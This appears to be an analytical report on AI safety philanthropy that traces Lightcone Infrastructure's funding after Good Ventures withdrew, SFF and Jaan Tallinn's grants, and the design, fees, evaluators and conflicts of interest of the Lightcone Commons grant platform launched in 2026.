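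## Lightcone after Good Ventures reduced its support, 2022 to 2025

Lightcone is a useful test of whether Tallinn's funding is independent of effective altruist funders, because it received large grants from both in 2022. Open Philanthropy awarded it $4.5 million over two years for work that included LessWrong and a shared office in Berkeley, and SFF recommended $1 million for it in the same year. Good Ventures then withdrew its support. SFF's grants should have continued if it is a separate channel, and grown if it also makes up for what effective altruist funders withdraw.

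Good Ventures began withdrawing its support for Lightcone before it announced that it was doing so. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) records a further award of $2.96 million in October 2023, again over two years. Open Philanthropy set aside $2.59 million of this for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, meaning a final payment that gives an organisation time to find other funding. Habryka says that by the end of 2024 Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone.

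### Two series of grants

The other series comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) list of grants. The table lists each award under the year it was made, and all the SFF money in it came from Tallinn.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | SFF, through the S-process | SFF, through its Initiative Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4,500,000 | $1,000,000 | – |
| 2023 | $2,960,000 | $2,143,000 | – |
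| 2024 | – | $513,500 | $1,920,000 |
| 2025 | – | $1,311,000 | – |

S-process grants did not replace the support Lightcone lost from Good Ventures. They fell from $3.14 million in 2022 and 2023 combined to $1.82 million in 2024 and 2025 combined, although SFF's rounds distributed somewhat more money in the second period. Lightcone's share of the rounds fell from about 7% in 2023 to under 3% in 2024 and under 4% in 2025. About half of the 2025 award depended on Lightcone first raising money from other donors.

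Most of what Tallinn gave in 2024 came through the Initiative Committee, which makes grants that nobody has applied for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* advises people with a proposal to apply to the S-process, and doesn't promise to read messages sent to the committee. The committee gave Lightcone $1.72 million for general support and $200,000 for prototypes of the chip features that SFF was funding that year. With these grants included, Tallinn's awards rose by about $600,000 between the first two years and the last two, which is 8% of the $7.46 million that Open Philanthropy had awarded.

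Even this small rise may not have given Lightcone more to spend on its work. FTX, by then bankrupt, had sued Lightcone over grants from its Future Fund, and Lightcone settled for about $1.7 million. Habryka has said that Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp helped with the settlement. The committee's $1.72 million was probably that help, since the two sums are so close. If so, the money went to FTX. Habryka also said that Tallinn would recover part of his help from later SFF recommendations, so Lightcone may have received less than the published award amounts.

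The dates of the awards don't show when the money arrived. If Open Philanthropy paid both grants in equal monthly amounts, Lightcone received almost $3 million from it in 2024, more than in any other year. In that case, SFF's recommenders could reasonably have thought that Lightcone was still well funded. Habryka's account suggests that it was short of money. For six to eight months of 2024, he said, Lightcone's staff took on average half their normal pay. He gave up his entire salary and donated about $300,000. Legal costs and interest payments contributed to the shortage, so Good Ventures' reduced support doesn't explain all of it.

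Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, who had earlier funded SFF rounds, also gave Lightcone $1 million each in 2023. At the end of 2024 Lightcone asked the public for $3 million to cover the next twelve months, and it raised more than $1 million. It also expected its Berkeley conference venue, Lighthaven, to earn about $2.6 million in 2025 and roughly cover its own costs. A recommender who knew this might have preferred another applicant with fewer ways of raising money.

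Tallinn also provided the mortgage on Lighthaven, which costs Lightcone about $1 million a year in interest. Lightcone negotiated a delay of one payment from November 2024 to March 2025. The next payment was due in November 2025, so Lightcone owed about $2 million in interest in 2025, more than SFF recommended for it that year. Comparing grants alone leaves out both the benefit of the delay and the cost of the loan.

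Lightcone did not replace all the funding it had lost. Habryka said its spending had fallen from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. Some of that fall was due to the loss of FTX, another of its three big funders. Tallinn was the only one of the three still giving, which is good evidence that he didn't follow Good Ventures in withdrawing support. There is little evidence that he or SFF's recommenders tried to replace the money Good Ventures had stopped giving.

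### Why Good Ventures left

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term. It said this was because its leaders wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones they believed in more strongly and had the time and energy to engage with. It apologised to the affected grantees and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

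Good Ventures did not publish a full list of these sub-causes, but grantees and Open Philanthropy staff have since identified several. Good Ventures stopped funding rationality community building and work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, including farmed shrimp. It also limited what it would fund in right-of-centre AI policy and turned down a proposed new area, research on whether digital minds could matter morally. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some work on humanity's long-term future, but it did not name rationality community building.

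Habryka gave a different explanation in an interview for Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024, which restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. Projects had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, he said, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts admitted that the interview was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

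Moskovitz had already objected to this explanation in the online discussion of the 2024 announcement. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* collected some of his replies, in which he called "PR risk" too narrow a description. He said controversial grants also caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He wrote that he couldn't know every grantee, yet "I can't divorce myself from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise". Habryka answered that Moskovitz had corrected some misreadings but confirmed the broad outline.

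Moskovitz was blunter about rationalists. Another participant had asked which people with fringe opinions he meant, and thought it unfair to blame rationalists for them. Moskovitz replied that rationalists actively make room for such opinions through their "decoupling norms", which encourage judging an idea apart from its associations. He added that he couldn't control which norms effective altruists chose, but could control "whether I fuel it".

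Moskovitz didn't want to fund a culture he disapproved of, and would presumably have felt the same even if no journalist had noticed. He and Habryka largely agree, though, about how the decision was made. Moskovitz said he first tried to make narrow cuts, then turned to broad ones because he lacked the time to judge each case and didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement. A whole category of work could therefore lose its funding even if he would have had no objection to most of the grants in it.

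Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* adds that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted, and that this helped push Open Philanthropy to work with other donors. This might explain why Good Ventures turned down new causes, but it hardly explains why Good Ventures dropped Lightcone, because Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its giving and the work it dropped was a small part of its budget.

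There is also little sign that Open Philanthropy's staff had lost faith in Lightcone. Open Philanthropy used a 2020 survey of people doing promising work in its priority areas to estimate the cost-effectiveness of several organisations. Habryka reported that LessWrong came second, behind SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme. A staff member who had worked on earlier Lightcone grants wrote in late 2024 that Good Ventures had withdrawn before Open Philanthropy decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. The staff member didn't know what the decision would have been, but thought Lightcone could reasonably be among the best options for donors who shared its goals.

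Moskovitz resumed funding Lightcone through SFF's main 2026 round. SFF had presented Tallinn as the only funder of its 2026 rounds, but its grant list now shows Moskovitz as a second funder of the main round. He gave Lightcone $3,011,000, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's last award and more than he gave any other recipient in the round. Tallinn committed $671,000, most of it apparently as a matching pledge. Moskovitz has also put money into Lightcone Commons. He may have changed his mind about Lightcone, or he may find such grants easier to accept when people outside Open Philanthropy recommend them. Either way, SFF passes the money test less clearly than it did up to 2025.

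### Other groups in the fields Good Ventures left

Good Ventures notified the affected grantees itself, so outsiders often have difficulty knowing who lost a grant. The four groups below work in fields that Good Ventures left or restricted, so they are likely but unconfirmed cases. The amounts are SFF's awards.

| Group | Field | 2022–2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Right-of-centre technology policy | $189,000 | $518,000 | $777,000 |
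| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Humanity's long-term future | – | $170,000 | $60,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Rationality training | $450,000 | – | – |
| Sentience Institute | Moral status of animals and digital minds | $50,000 | – | – |

The Foundation for American Innovation's SFF award quadrupled between late 2023 and 2025, but SFF's rounds grew almost as fast. The foundation received between 2% and 3% of the recommended money in each of the three rounds. SFF's overall growth is therefore enough to explain the larger award, even though it looks like the best example of SFF making up for a loss.

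The Macrostrategy Research Initiative, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, received a modest grant in 2024 and a smaller one in 2025. The Center for Applied Rationality and the Sentience Institute received nothing for their own work in either year. They may not have applied, and SFF can recommend money through the S-process only to groups that do. In 2025, SFF recommended $85,000 for FABRIC, which runs rationality camps for teenagers, including $75,000 as a matching pledge. No group known mainly for its work on wild animals or invertebrates appears on the list for either year, and SFF didn't open a round for animal welfare until 2026.

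These results match Lightcone's. SFF supported some of the work that Good Ventures no longer wanted to fund, in amounts that reflected its recommenders' own priorities. A group that lost a Good Ventures grant could apply to SFF but couldn't expect SFF to replace the money.

### Lightcone's double role

Lightcone helped build the software SFF uses to choose grants and also applied for SFF grants. Habryka had been a recommender in four of SFF's early rounds. SFF hasn't named him as a recommender since 2021, though some recommenders are anonymous. The 2021 panel's conflict rules kept Mowshowitz from discussing or funding Lightcone, but SFF hasn't published who was recused on later panels.

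According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's breakdown of the 2025 round, the Main Track supplied $1,245,000 of Lightcone's $1,311,000, or 95%. The Freedom Track, on which Mowshowitz served, supplied only $26,000, as one might expect if he stood aside again. MIRI's Bourgon and Soares were both on the Main Track. A rule against funding one's own employer would not have stopped them from supporting Lightcone, but the figures don't show whether they did.

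The Initiative Committee's grant was larger than any S-process award to Lightcone between 2022 and 2025 except the $1,733,000 of early 2023, but it is weak evidence of what independent evaluators thought Lightcone deserved. It did not have to pass through a panel of recommenders. If it did pay for the FTX settlement, Tallinn was also helping an organisation that owed him money on a mortgage and whose collapse would have hurt him as a lender, though he was free to do so with his own money.

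Habryka avoided the conflict of interest by not applying to programmes that he ran or worked for. Lightspeed's results, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published, therefore include nothing for Lightcone. Lightcone has also never applied to the LTFF, where he worked part-time, or to its sister fund for effective altruist infrastructure. He argues that Lightcone's work on grantmaking therefore reduces the money it can raise. This is true of those three funds but less true of SFF. Lightcone continued to apply there while helping with the software, and SFF recommended almost $5 million for it through the S-process from 2022 to 2025.

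In the 2024 discussion, Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund his work on SFF and Lightspeed and had discouraged him from doing it. A commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for a system that gave away his own money, and said that if Open Philanthropy had supplied the grants, the programme would have had no independent donor. Habryka replied that he had wanted Open Philanthropy to cover only development and running costs, and that Lightspeed was meant to attract donors beyond Tallinn. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had discouraged Habryka, and that he too wanted these causes to have more funders.

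## Lightcone Commons, 2026

Habryka had wanted Lightspeed to attract donors besides Tallinn, but it hardly did. His next attempt, Lightcone Commons, opened in July 2026 with eight funders on its provisional list. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and hoped to distribute at least as much every three months. At that rate, the platform would distribute $60 million or more a year, well above the $34 million that SFF recommended in 2025.

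Lightcone has since decided the first round's grants, and by mid-November the Lightcone Commons website linked to a report on what the round had funded. The funding figures below come from Habryka's July announcement, so they describe the plan rather than the outcome.

### Rounds and fees

Applications for the first round closed on August 23. Habryka promised recommendations by about October 23 and money within a month after that. Anyone who applied a day late would hear back in January 2027. A commenter calculated that applicants would wait two to five months for an answer, and thought this slow. Habryka replied that only the first round would stop taking applications early, so the average wait would be nearer two months. But his earlier instructions had set the deadline two months before each round's decisions, which supports the commenter. Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, the later instructions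 for applicants, doesn't mention that deadline, so he may have dropped it.

He hopes to hold monthly rounds, probably from early 2027, and thinks the typical wait would then be two to three weeks, shorter than the LTFF's median of 29 days. He also wants direct grantors, the platform's equivalent of SFF speculators, to give most successful applicants part of their money within two weeks, but he expected few such grants in the first round.

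Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder after a call with Habryka. He asks that they have a substantial chance of distributing $50,000 or more in the coming round and that they be discreet about what applicants tell them. Funders can read every application and nearly every evaluation before they commit any money.

Funders pay a 5% fee, with 2% going to the evaluators whose advice they follow and 3% to Lightcone. On a $20 million round, evaluators would receive up to $400,000 and Lightcone up to $600,000, more than the $500,000 a year Habryka thought he needed to restart Lightspeed. The real amounts are probably lower, because the largest funders get a discount and a fund that brings its own employee as an evaluator can agree to waive the 2%. Lightcone charges its 3% even to funders who pay their grantees themselves. For the others, it runs a nonprofit and a company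 that handle checks, contracts and payments.

### What Habryka changed

Lightcone Commons uses the S-process for its basic calculation and splits costs in proportion to budgets. Most of the changes affect who is considered and how much work evaluators have to do.

Speculation grants no longer determine which applications are considered. An application that no direct grantor has funded enters the round on the same terms as the rest.

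Evaluators can also ignore applications. At SFF, as Habryka understands it, at least one recommender investigates each application, but Lightcone Commons doesn't guarantee that. An evaluator who knows nothing about biosecurity can leave those applications to others, which saves time and probably prevents some bad grants. But an applicant whose field no evaluator covers may never get a serious reading.

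Lightcone Commons has no tracks or theme rounds because Habryka considers them too opinionated for a platform he wants to be neutral. Funders can run their own calls for proposals on it, and at least one has. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by Ought, the nonprofit whose 2021 grant Mowshowitz had doubted. The fund is for work on how people reason and find out what is true, and its applicants also enter the standard round.

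Evaluators can stay on from one round to the next, updating a ranking instead of starting again. Habryka tells them to expect at least 40 to 50 hours at the beginning and 20 to 30 hours a quarter afterwards. A first year of four rounds would take at least 100 hours, compared with the 30 hours that SFF asks for in its yearly round.

### Whose money was in the first round

Habryka warned that the list of funders could change at any time. In July it looked like this:

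| Funder | Planned amount | Share of listed total |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million | 41% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million | 21% |
| Anonymous donor | $3 million or more | 12% |
| Another anonymous donor | $2 million or more | 8% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million | 8% |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million | 8% |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 | 0.8% |
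| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 | 0.4% |
| **Total** | **About $24.3 million** | |

Moskovitz, the LTFF and its sister fund together planned to give $9 million, or 37%, slightly less than Tallinn. The effective altruist share would rise to 58% if both anonymous donors were also effective altruists. It would fall to 16% without Moskovitz, who is listed under his own name and not through Coefficient Giving. But excluding him would be hard to justify, since his fortune is the main source of effective altruist funding for AI safety.

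Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on $10 million from other funders. The others on the list planned to give $14.3 million, but only $5.3 million without the effective altruist money. If Moskovitz alone had withdrawn, the total would have fallen to $9.3 million, just under the threshold, unless the anonymous donors gave more than their stated minimums. So on the July figures, Tallinn's contribution depended on effective altruist funders also contributing. SFF and Lightspeed had never depended on them in this way.

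It is also unclear how much of this was new money. Tallinn and Moskovitz both fund SFF's main 2026 round, and either may give less there because he now gives through Lightcone. A commenter on Habryka's post pointed out that a charity could use a Coefficient Giving grant to get matching money from Moskovitz on Lightcone Commons, or an SFF grant to get it from Tallinn, so the donor would be matching his own money. Habryka answered that he didn't expect many people to ask for matching grants. That may be right, but someone who adds up the budgets of SFF, Lightcone Commons and Coefficient Giving can still mistake money from two donors for money from many.

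Funding for later rounds looked less secure. Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. If that figure includes his first $5 million, only $5 million would be left for the other three rounds. The LTFF is closing, so it may not repeat its $2 million contribution. Unless Tallinn gives much more, Habryka needs new donors to keep distributing about $20 million every quarter.

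### The evaluators, and who chooses them

Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round. The last column uses the same rough classification as for SFF's recommenders.

| Evaluator | Affiliation | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of MIRI | Rationalist |
| Nate Soares | President of MIRI | Rationalist |
| Oliver Habryka | Chief executive of Lightcone Infrastructure | Rationalist |
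| Zvi Mowshowitz | Blogger on AI | Rationalist |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | Author of the blog Aceso Under Glass | Rationalist |
| Caleb Parikh | Head of the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Effective altruist |
| Yafah Edelman | Chief strategy officer of the research group Epoch AI | Other |

Katja Grace of AI Impacts agreed to join from a later round. Habryka said these were some of the confirmed evaluators, so there may have been more. As a group, the seven named evaluators, two of whom are from MIRI, lean further towards the rationalists than any panel SFF has made public.

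Evaluators join the platform only if a funder brings them in or Habryka personally selects them. At SFF, Tallinn helps choose the recommenders. On Lightcone Commons, he and the other funders can add evaluators, but Habryka doesn't need their approval for his own choices. The funders decide how much money each evaluator directs. Even if Habryka filled the list with rationalists, the funders could have other advisers direct most of the money, or pick projects themselves.

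The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund probably did something like this. Habryka suggests that funds bring their staff as evaluators and use their usual procedures to rank projects. If both followed Parikh's ranking, then Parikh, who heads two effective altruist funds, chose where at least $4 million went. It is harder to guess what Moskovitz did. In 2024 he had said he didn't want to fuel some of the rationalists' norms, yet most of the advisers available here were rationalists. He could ignore all of them, but that would take more work. Habryka recommends about 50 hours for a funder who wants to choose projects directly, but says that one who brings a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three.

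Habryka also listed ten people he would like to recruit, stressing that none had agreed. They included Scott Alexander; Ajeya Cotra, who used to direct AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving; Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research; and Rohin Shah, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind. A panel with several of them would be much harder to call rationalist.

Evaluators may use a pseudonym, but Habryka is less likely to select someone who wants one, and new funders have less reason to trust a name they can't look up. SFF also has anonymous recommenders, but their anonymity is less of a problem because Tallinn knows who they are.

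### One pool of applications

Lightcone Commons also imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and a site called grantmaking.ai. The applicants got an email explaining how to edit the imported versions. Habryka hopes to exchange applications with other funders as well. Evaluators can also recommend projects that never applied anywhere.

This is mostly good for applicants. The form has four required parts (the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the logistics), and a single application can reach donors who would otherwise each want a separate one. Someone who wrote to the LTFF about an alignment project may now find a supporter at MIRI. Charities, individuals, companies and political advocacy groups can all apply. People in India and Russia will probably not get money, because Habryka has found it nearly impossible to send grants there. A researcher in India suggested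 paying for research as a commercial service, which might avoid the country's law on foreign donations, and Habryka promised to look into it. The warning about India was still on the application page in November.

A shared pool makes the channels less distinct, however. Before, an applicant the LTFF had turned down could write a new application to people who knew nothing about the first one. On Lightcone Commons, the head of the LTFF and the evaluators at MIRI can read the same application and, by default, see each other's rankings of it. They may still disagree, but one evaluator's bad impression can more easily influence the others. Applicants also give up some privacy. All funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see an application, except for any sensitive parts the applicant holds back, and any of them may ask outsiders for an opinion or reveal publicly that someone applied.

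The public may see less of the grantmaking on Lightcone Commons than of SFF's, because SFF publishes its recommendations with names and amounts. According to Lightcone Commons, funders can choose whether to announce their grants, and evaluators whether to publish their rankings. Lightcone has published a report on the first round, but if funders or evaluators keep parts of later rounds private, it will be harder to measure how much the platform's recipients overlap with Coefficient Giving's.

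### Why open it now

Habryka thinks most rich people give badly. Building a foundation takes years, and many donors hand the job to relatives or old friends, whose goals may differ from theirs. Good evaluators rarely want to work for a single donor. Applicants exaggerate, and facts about them are scattered across the internet. Many of the best grants are also too small to justify a donor's time. He argues that a platform can spread the cost of good evaluators over many donors and let them share what they know.

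He also complains that donor-chicken is unfair because it rewards whoever gives last, whereas the first investor in a good company gets the most shares for the money. He thinks donors who feel they always pay more than their share become discouraged and leave more to their families instead. This is plausible, but he offers no figures for how often it happens.

Some of Lightcone Commons' sales claims are too broad. It says on its website that the average wait for a charitable grant is more than six months and that funders are more interested in good publicity than in results. The LTFF, for example, usually answered much faster. The complaint about publicity resembles Habryka's account of why Good Ventures left. Moskovitz, now one of Habryka's largest funders, disputed that account.

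Mowshowitz gives the more urgent reason. Staff and investors at Anthropic and OpenAI can become rich enough to give on a large scale once their companies' shares are on the market. Many of them care about the risks of AI, but they are busy and their expertise is mostly in other fields. He expects that, without help, they will choose safe, well-known charities or give the money to cautious regranting organisations that all make the same mistakes. He also expects some to be deceived by people who prey on donors, and others to leave the money unused for years. He hopes that Lightcone Commons can prevent some of this, and that ordinary foundations will one day use it with their own evaluators, even for causes he cares less about.

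Anthropic's listing has made the first part of his prediction more likely, but the new donors would not make the field's funding much more diverse in one important respect. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that the AI model Claude put the chance at 10%, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. Together they supplied 62% of the money planned for the first round. If Anthropic employees join them, most of the platform's donors could become poorer in the same month. (Another of Chen's commenters wondered whether this would matter much, since AI safety funding might be worth less in a world where AI had stalled.)

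### Too many applications

SFF's 2026 recommenders struggled with about 200 applications, and Lightcone Commons seeks thousands. Mowshowitz expects it to handle that volume because evaluators can specialise and get help filtering applications before they start.

Lightcone's staff help evaluators by reading each application as it arrives. They rate it from one to five stars, label its subject, and attach a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Evaluators also get AI tools and a generous allowance for using language models. An evaluator with 50 hours to open all 1,000 applications would have three minutes for each, so most will presumably start with the highly rated ones.

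A commenter asked Habryka whether the staff would only check that applications were clear and complete, or also judge their impact before the evaluators saw them, and whether this would steer the money. The staff's star ratings don't exclude anyone, and evaluators can ignore them. But SFF's speculators act separately and risk their own budgets when they back a project, whereas the staff who rate applications for Lightcone all work for Habryka and lose nothing if a low rating is wrong. If few two-star projects get money, it will be hard to tell whether the staff judged well or the evaluators never looked. One test would be to hide the ratings from some evaluators and see whether their rankings change.

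### Candour

A person who controls grants may stop hearing the truth because the people around them want money. Mowshowitz expects wealthy AI employees to worry about this when they start giving, and says he worries about it for himself and the other evaluators. He says his work for SFF has not had this effect so far, which has reassured him. This is only modest evidence, since it is hard to notice that your friends have become less frank. The pressure may also grow, because SFF's rounds end, but an evaluator on Lightcone Commons can always look into one more organisation or try to attract more money. He deals with this by reminding himself that people trust him with grants because he spends his time understanding things and writing about them.

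Evaluators may also be less frank with each other because they have to criticise organisations whose leaders are on the same platform. Rankings are open by default, so Soares and Yudkowsky can see where everyone has put MIRI, and Edelman can do the same for Epoch AI. Evaluators can restrict who sees their written assessments, and Habryka expects more of them to do this as the number of funders grows. They could then write more honestly, but fewer people could notice if an evaluator's stated reasons didn't match their ranking.

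The same overlap creates conflicts of interest. Habryka places no restrictions on which organisations evaluators may recommend, and his launch post contains no recusal rule like the one SFF's 2021 panel followed. Several evaluators help run organisations that depend on donations. Most of *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is an appeal from Balsa Research, the think tank Mowshowitz founded, for $650,000 to fund its work on reforming an American shipping law. The appeal doesn't mean he recommended Balsa on the platform, but if he did, the other evaluators and the funders could see it in his ranking, and a funder who disapproved could send less money through him. This safeguard is weaker than a recusal rule because it works only if a funder checks the ranking.

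### Paying evaluators a percentage

Lightspeed paid each evaluator a flat $20,000. On Lightcone Commons, an evaluator earns $20,000 for directing $1 million and $60,000 for directing $3 million, which is $1,200 an hour if the work takes 50 hours. The fee should help recruit people with well-paid alternatives. It also rewards evaluators for explaining their rankings, since funders are unlikely to follow a ranking they don't understand.

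But an evaluator earns nothing by advising a donor to keep the money. Mowshowitz thought his 2021 colleagues might have sent back $500,000 if they had had a larger budget. An evaluator who did that now would forgo $10,000 in fees. The fee also favours big grants. An evaluator earns as much from one grant of $500,000 as from ten of $50,000, which take far more reading, although Habryka thinks that many of the most effective grants are small. And because Tallinn planned to supply 41% of the money, an evaluator could gain a lot by agreeing with him. Evaluators could earn up to $200,000 in fees from his $10 million.

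Evaluators won't necessarily behave badly. People like Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky value their reputations more than a fee. Funders also see the proposed grants before they commit, and can drop an evaluator in the next round. The incentive is more likely to matter for less established evaluators who come to rely on the income.

Lightcone's own incentive is larger. At $60 million to $100 million a year, its 3% would bring in $1.8 million to $3 million before discounts. Lightcone was spending roughly $3 million a year at the end of 2024, so it would have a strong financial reason to keep donors giving. Its chief executive also selects evaluators, oversees the staff who rate applications and makes recommendations himself. If two funders keep changing their allocations in response to each other, he can remove one of them from the round.

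But Lightcone needs some dependable income. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked why donors should rely on an organisation that seems close to bankruptcy every time it fundraises. Fees would make bankruptcy less likely, at least while AI fortunes last. Habryka also plans to publish the platform's code within a few months of the launch, so that someone else could run a copy if Lightcone failed or if users lost confidence in him.

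## What the cases share and where they differ

Tallinn was the largest named funder of every programme, and all of them used some version of the S-process. The latest round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the least like the others. SFF's published results for its 2026 main round show that it expects to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. Based on the totals in SFF's announcements and those for the two latest years, S-process rounds, including Lightspeed, have distributed or committed about $210 million since 2019. The 2026 round accounts for 30% of that, and nearly half of the round's money came from Moskovitz.

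### The cases against the four tests

In the table, Moskovitz, Good Ventures, the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) count as effective altruist funders. "Institutions" means organisations that belong to the movement or used to receive SFF's money through its charities.

| Programme | Money from effective altruist funders | Who advised the donors | Share to effective altruist institutions | Counterfactual |
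|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF S-process rounds, 2019–2022 | None of $45 million | Panels of six, many of them anonymous | 19% | One recommender thought there was too much money |
| Lightspeed, 2023 | None listed, of $9.6 million | Five evaluators, unnamed at launch | 11% | Some grants may have replaced SFF's |
| SFF main rounds, 2024–2025 | None of $55 million | Panels of twelve | 11%, then 5% | Did not make up for Good Ventures' withdrawal from Lightcone |
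| SFF main round, 2026 | 46% of $63 million | Three tracks of recommenders | About 5% | One recommender wanted to fund far more |
| Lightcone Commons, first round as planned | 37% of $24 million | Seven named evaluators, five of them rationalists | Unknown | Tallinn's $10 million required $10 million from others |

On the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list, Moskovitz's 2026 grants add up to $29.0 million and Tallinn's to $34.1 million. About $9.0 million of Tallinn's total appears to be matching pledges, which he pays only if recipients raise money elsewhere. Without those pledges, Tallinn put about $25.1 million into the round, less than Moskovitz did.

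The share of the money that comes from effective altruist funders has risen and is now large, while the share that goes to effective altruist institutions has fallen by about three quarters. In 2021 Tallinn gave money to the LTFF, whose managers picked the projects. In 2026 Moskovitz gave money through SFF, where the LTFF received nothing and Lightcone received more of his money than any other recipient. A funder can adjust the final amounts, so we can't attribute every one of his grants to the recommenders. But they reviewed the applications, and Coefficient Giving's staff did not run the round.

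Donors make the final decision in every programme, so the choice test depends on how they make it and whom they listen to. The counterfactual column has the weakest evidence, mostly the opinions of a few participants and the case of Lightcone. No programme has published a systematic check of what happened to the applicants it rejected.

### How far the recipients overlap

Four of the ten organisations for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended the most money in 2025 received money from Moskovitz in the 2026 round.

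| Recipient | SFF 2025, from Tallinn | SFF 2026, from Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | – |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | – |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | – |
| SecureDNA | $1,500,000 | $662,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $1,360,000 |
| RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | – |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | – |
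| FAR AI | $919,000 | $771,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | – |

The four account for 38% of the money SFF recommended to the ten. This is a minimum, because it leaves out the grants that Coefficient Giving and the LTFF made themselves. Counting Open Philanthropy's large past grants to MIRI and RAND would raise the overlap to at least six of the ten and 58% of the money. Counting the LTFF's grants could add more shared recipients but probably wouldn't raise the share of money much, since most of its grants are small.

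Moskovitz may also have skipped some organisations because Coefficient Giving already supports them, so a blank in the last column could hide an overlap. Choosing the ten largest recipients, on the other hand, makes overlap more likely, because an organisation that can use $1 million is usually well established and known to every funder in the field.

The overlap is higher when measured from Moskovitz's side. About $15.7 million of his $29.0 million, or 54%, went to organisations that Tallinn had funded in the 2025 round. Both men chose from SFF's pool of applicants, so some of this overlap comes from the pool rather than their tastes.

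Tallinn and Moskovitz made quite different choices within the pool. Tallinn put $15.0 million, or 44% of his money, into 45 entries to which Moskovitz gave nothing, including $2.2 million for METR and $1.3 million for the AI Futures Project. The other 70 entries list both men, but often with very unequal amounts. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation got $1,168,000 from Moskovitz and $190,000 from Tallinn, nearly all of that a matching pledge. Oath Technologies got $2,732,000 from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz. If the two had shared the same priorities, the S-process would have divided each grant between them roughly in proportion to their budgets.

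When two funders support the same group, they may have judged it the same way, or there may have been few other groups to support. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation had looked for opportunities it was missing and was somewhat surprised by how few were both excellent and ready for funding. He also said that a shortage of grantmakers had been holding the work back. Funders would be more likely to choose the same recipients if good projects were scarce, but a funder with too few staff would miss good projects that others could find.

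Habryka's estimate of how many good requests Lightspeed received suggests there were many more projects worth funding than Favaloro's account does. The two accounts are compatible if most of those requests were small. Favaloro was writing about technical research, and a large funder with few staff has little time for a $30,000 grant to one person.

Funders can also share recipients because one of them helped to create the organisation. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes headhunting founders as part of the job and credits grantmakers like Coefficient Giving with starting organisations that would not otherwise exist. SFF's recommenders mostly review applications. If Coefficient Giving recruits a founder and SFF funds the resulting organisation two years later, the overlap reflects a division of labour. Tallinn's money might help the organisation grow,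 but he would have had little to do with starting it.

Low overlap in recipients can also wrongly suggest that two grantmakers have different donors. Lightspeed and SFF had the same main donor in 2023 but shared few recipients. We can learn more from a list of recipients about who evaluated the applications than about who funded the grants.

### Money that passes through two funds

In its report for May 2021, EA Funds said that the LTFF had applied to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million to fill a funding gap. Tallinn gave it $2.09 million through SFF's two rounds that year. The LTFF expected to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021, so the two grants could have covered between a quarter and 70% of its budget.

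Tallinn gave the LTFF $2.85 million, including the $762,000 that SFF and Lightspeed recommended in 2023. He also gave $699,000 to the EA Infrastructure Fund, $530,000 to the ARM Fund and about $1.4 million to Longview Philanthropy. In total, about $5.5 million of his published grants went to grantmakers with roots in effective altruism.

In 2026 some of these funds became donors to a rationalist-run programme. *Lightcone Commons* provisionally lists the LTFF and the ARM Fund at about $2 million each. Little of that can have come from the money Tallinn gave them earlier. The LTFF was badly short of cash by September 2023, so it has almost certainly spent what he gave it. The ARM Fund received its $530,000 in 2024, and even if it had kept all of it, that would cover only about a quarter of its planned contribution.

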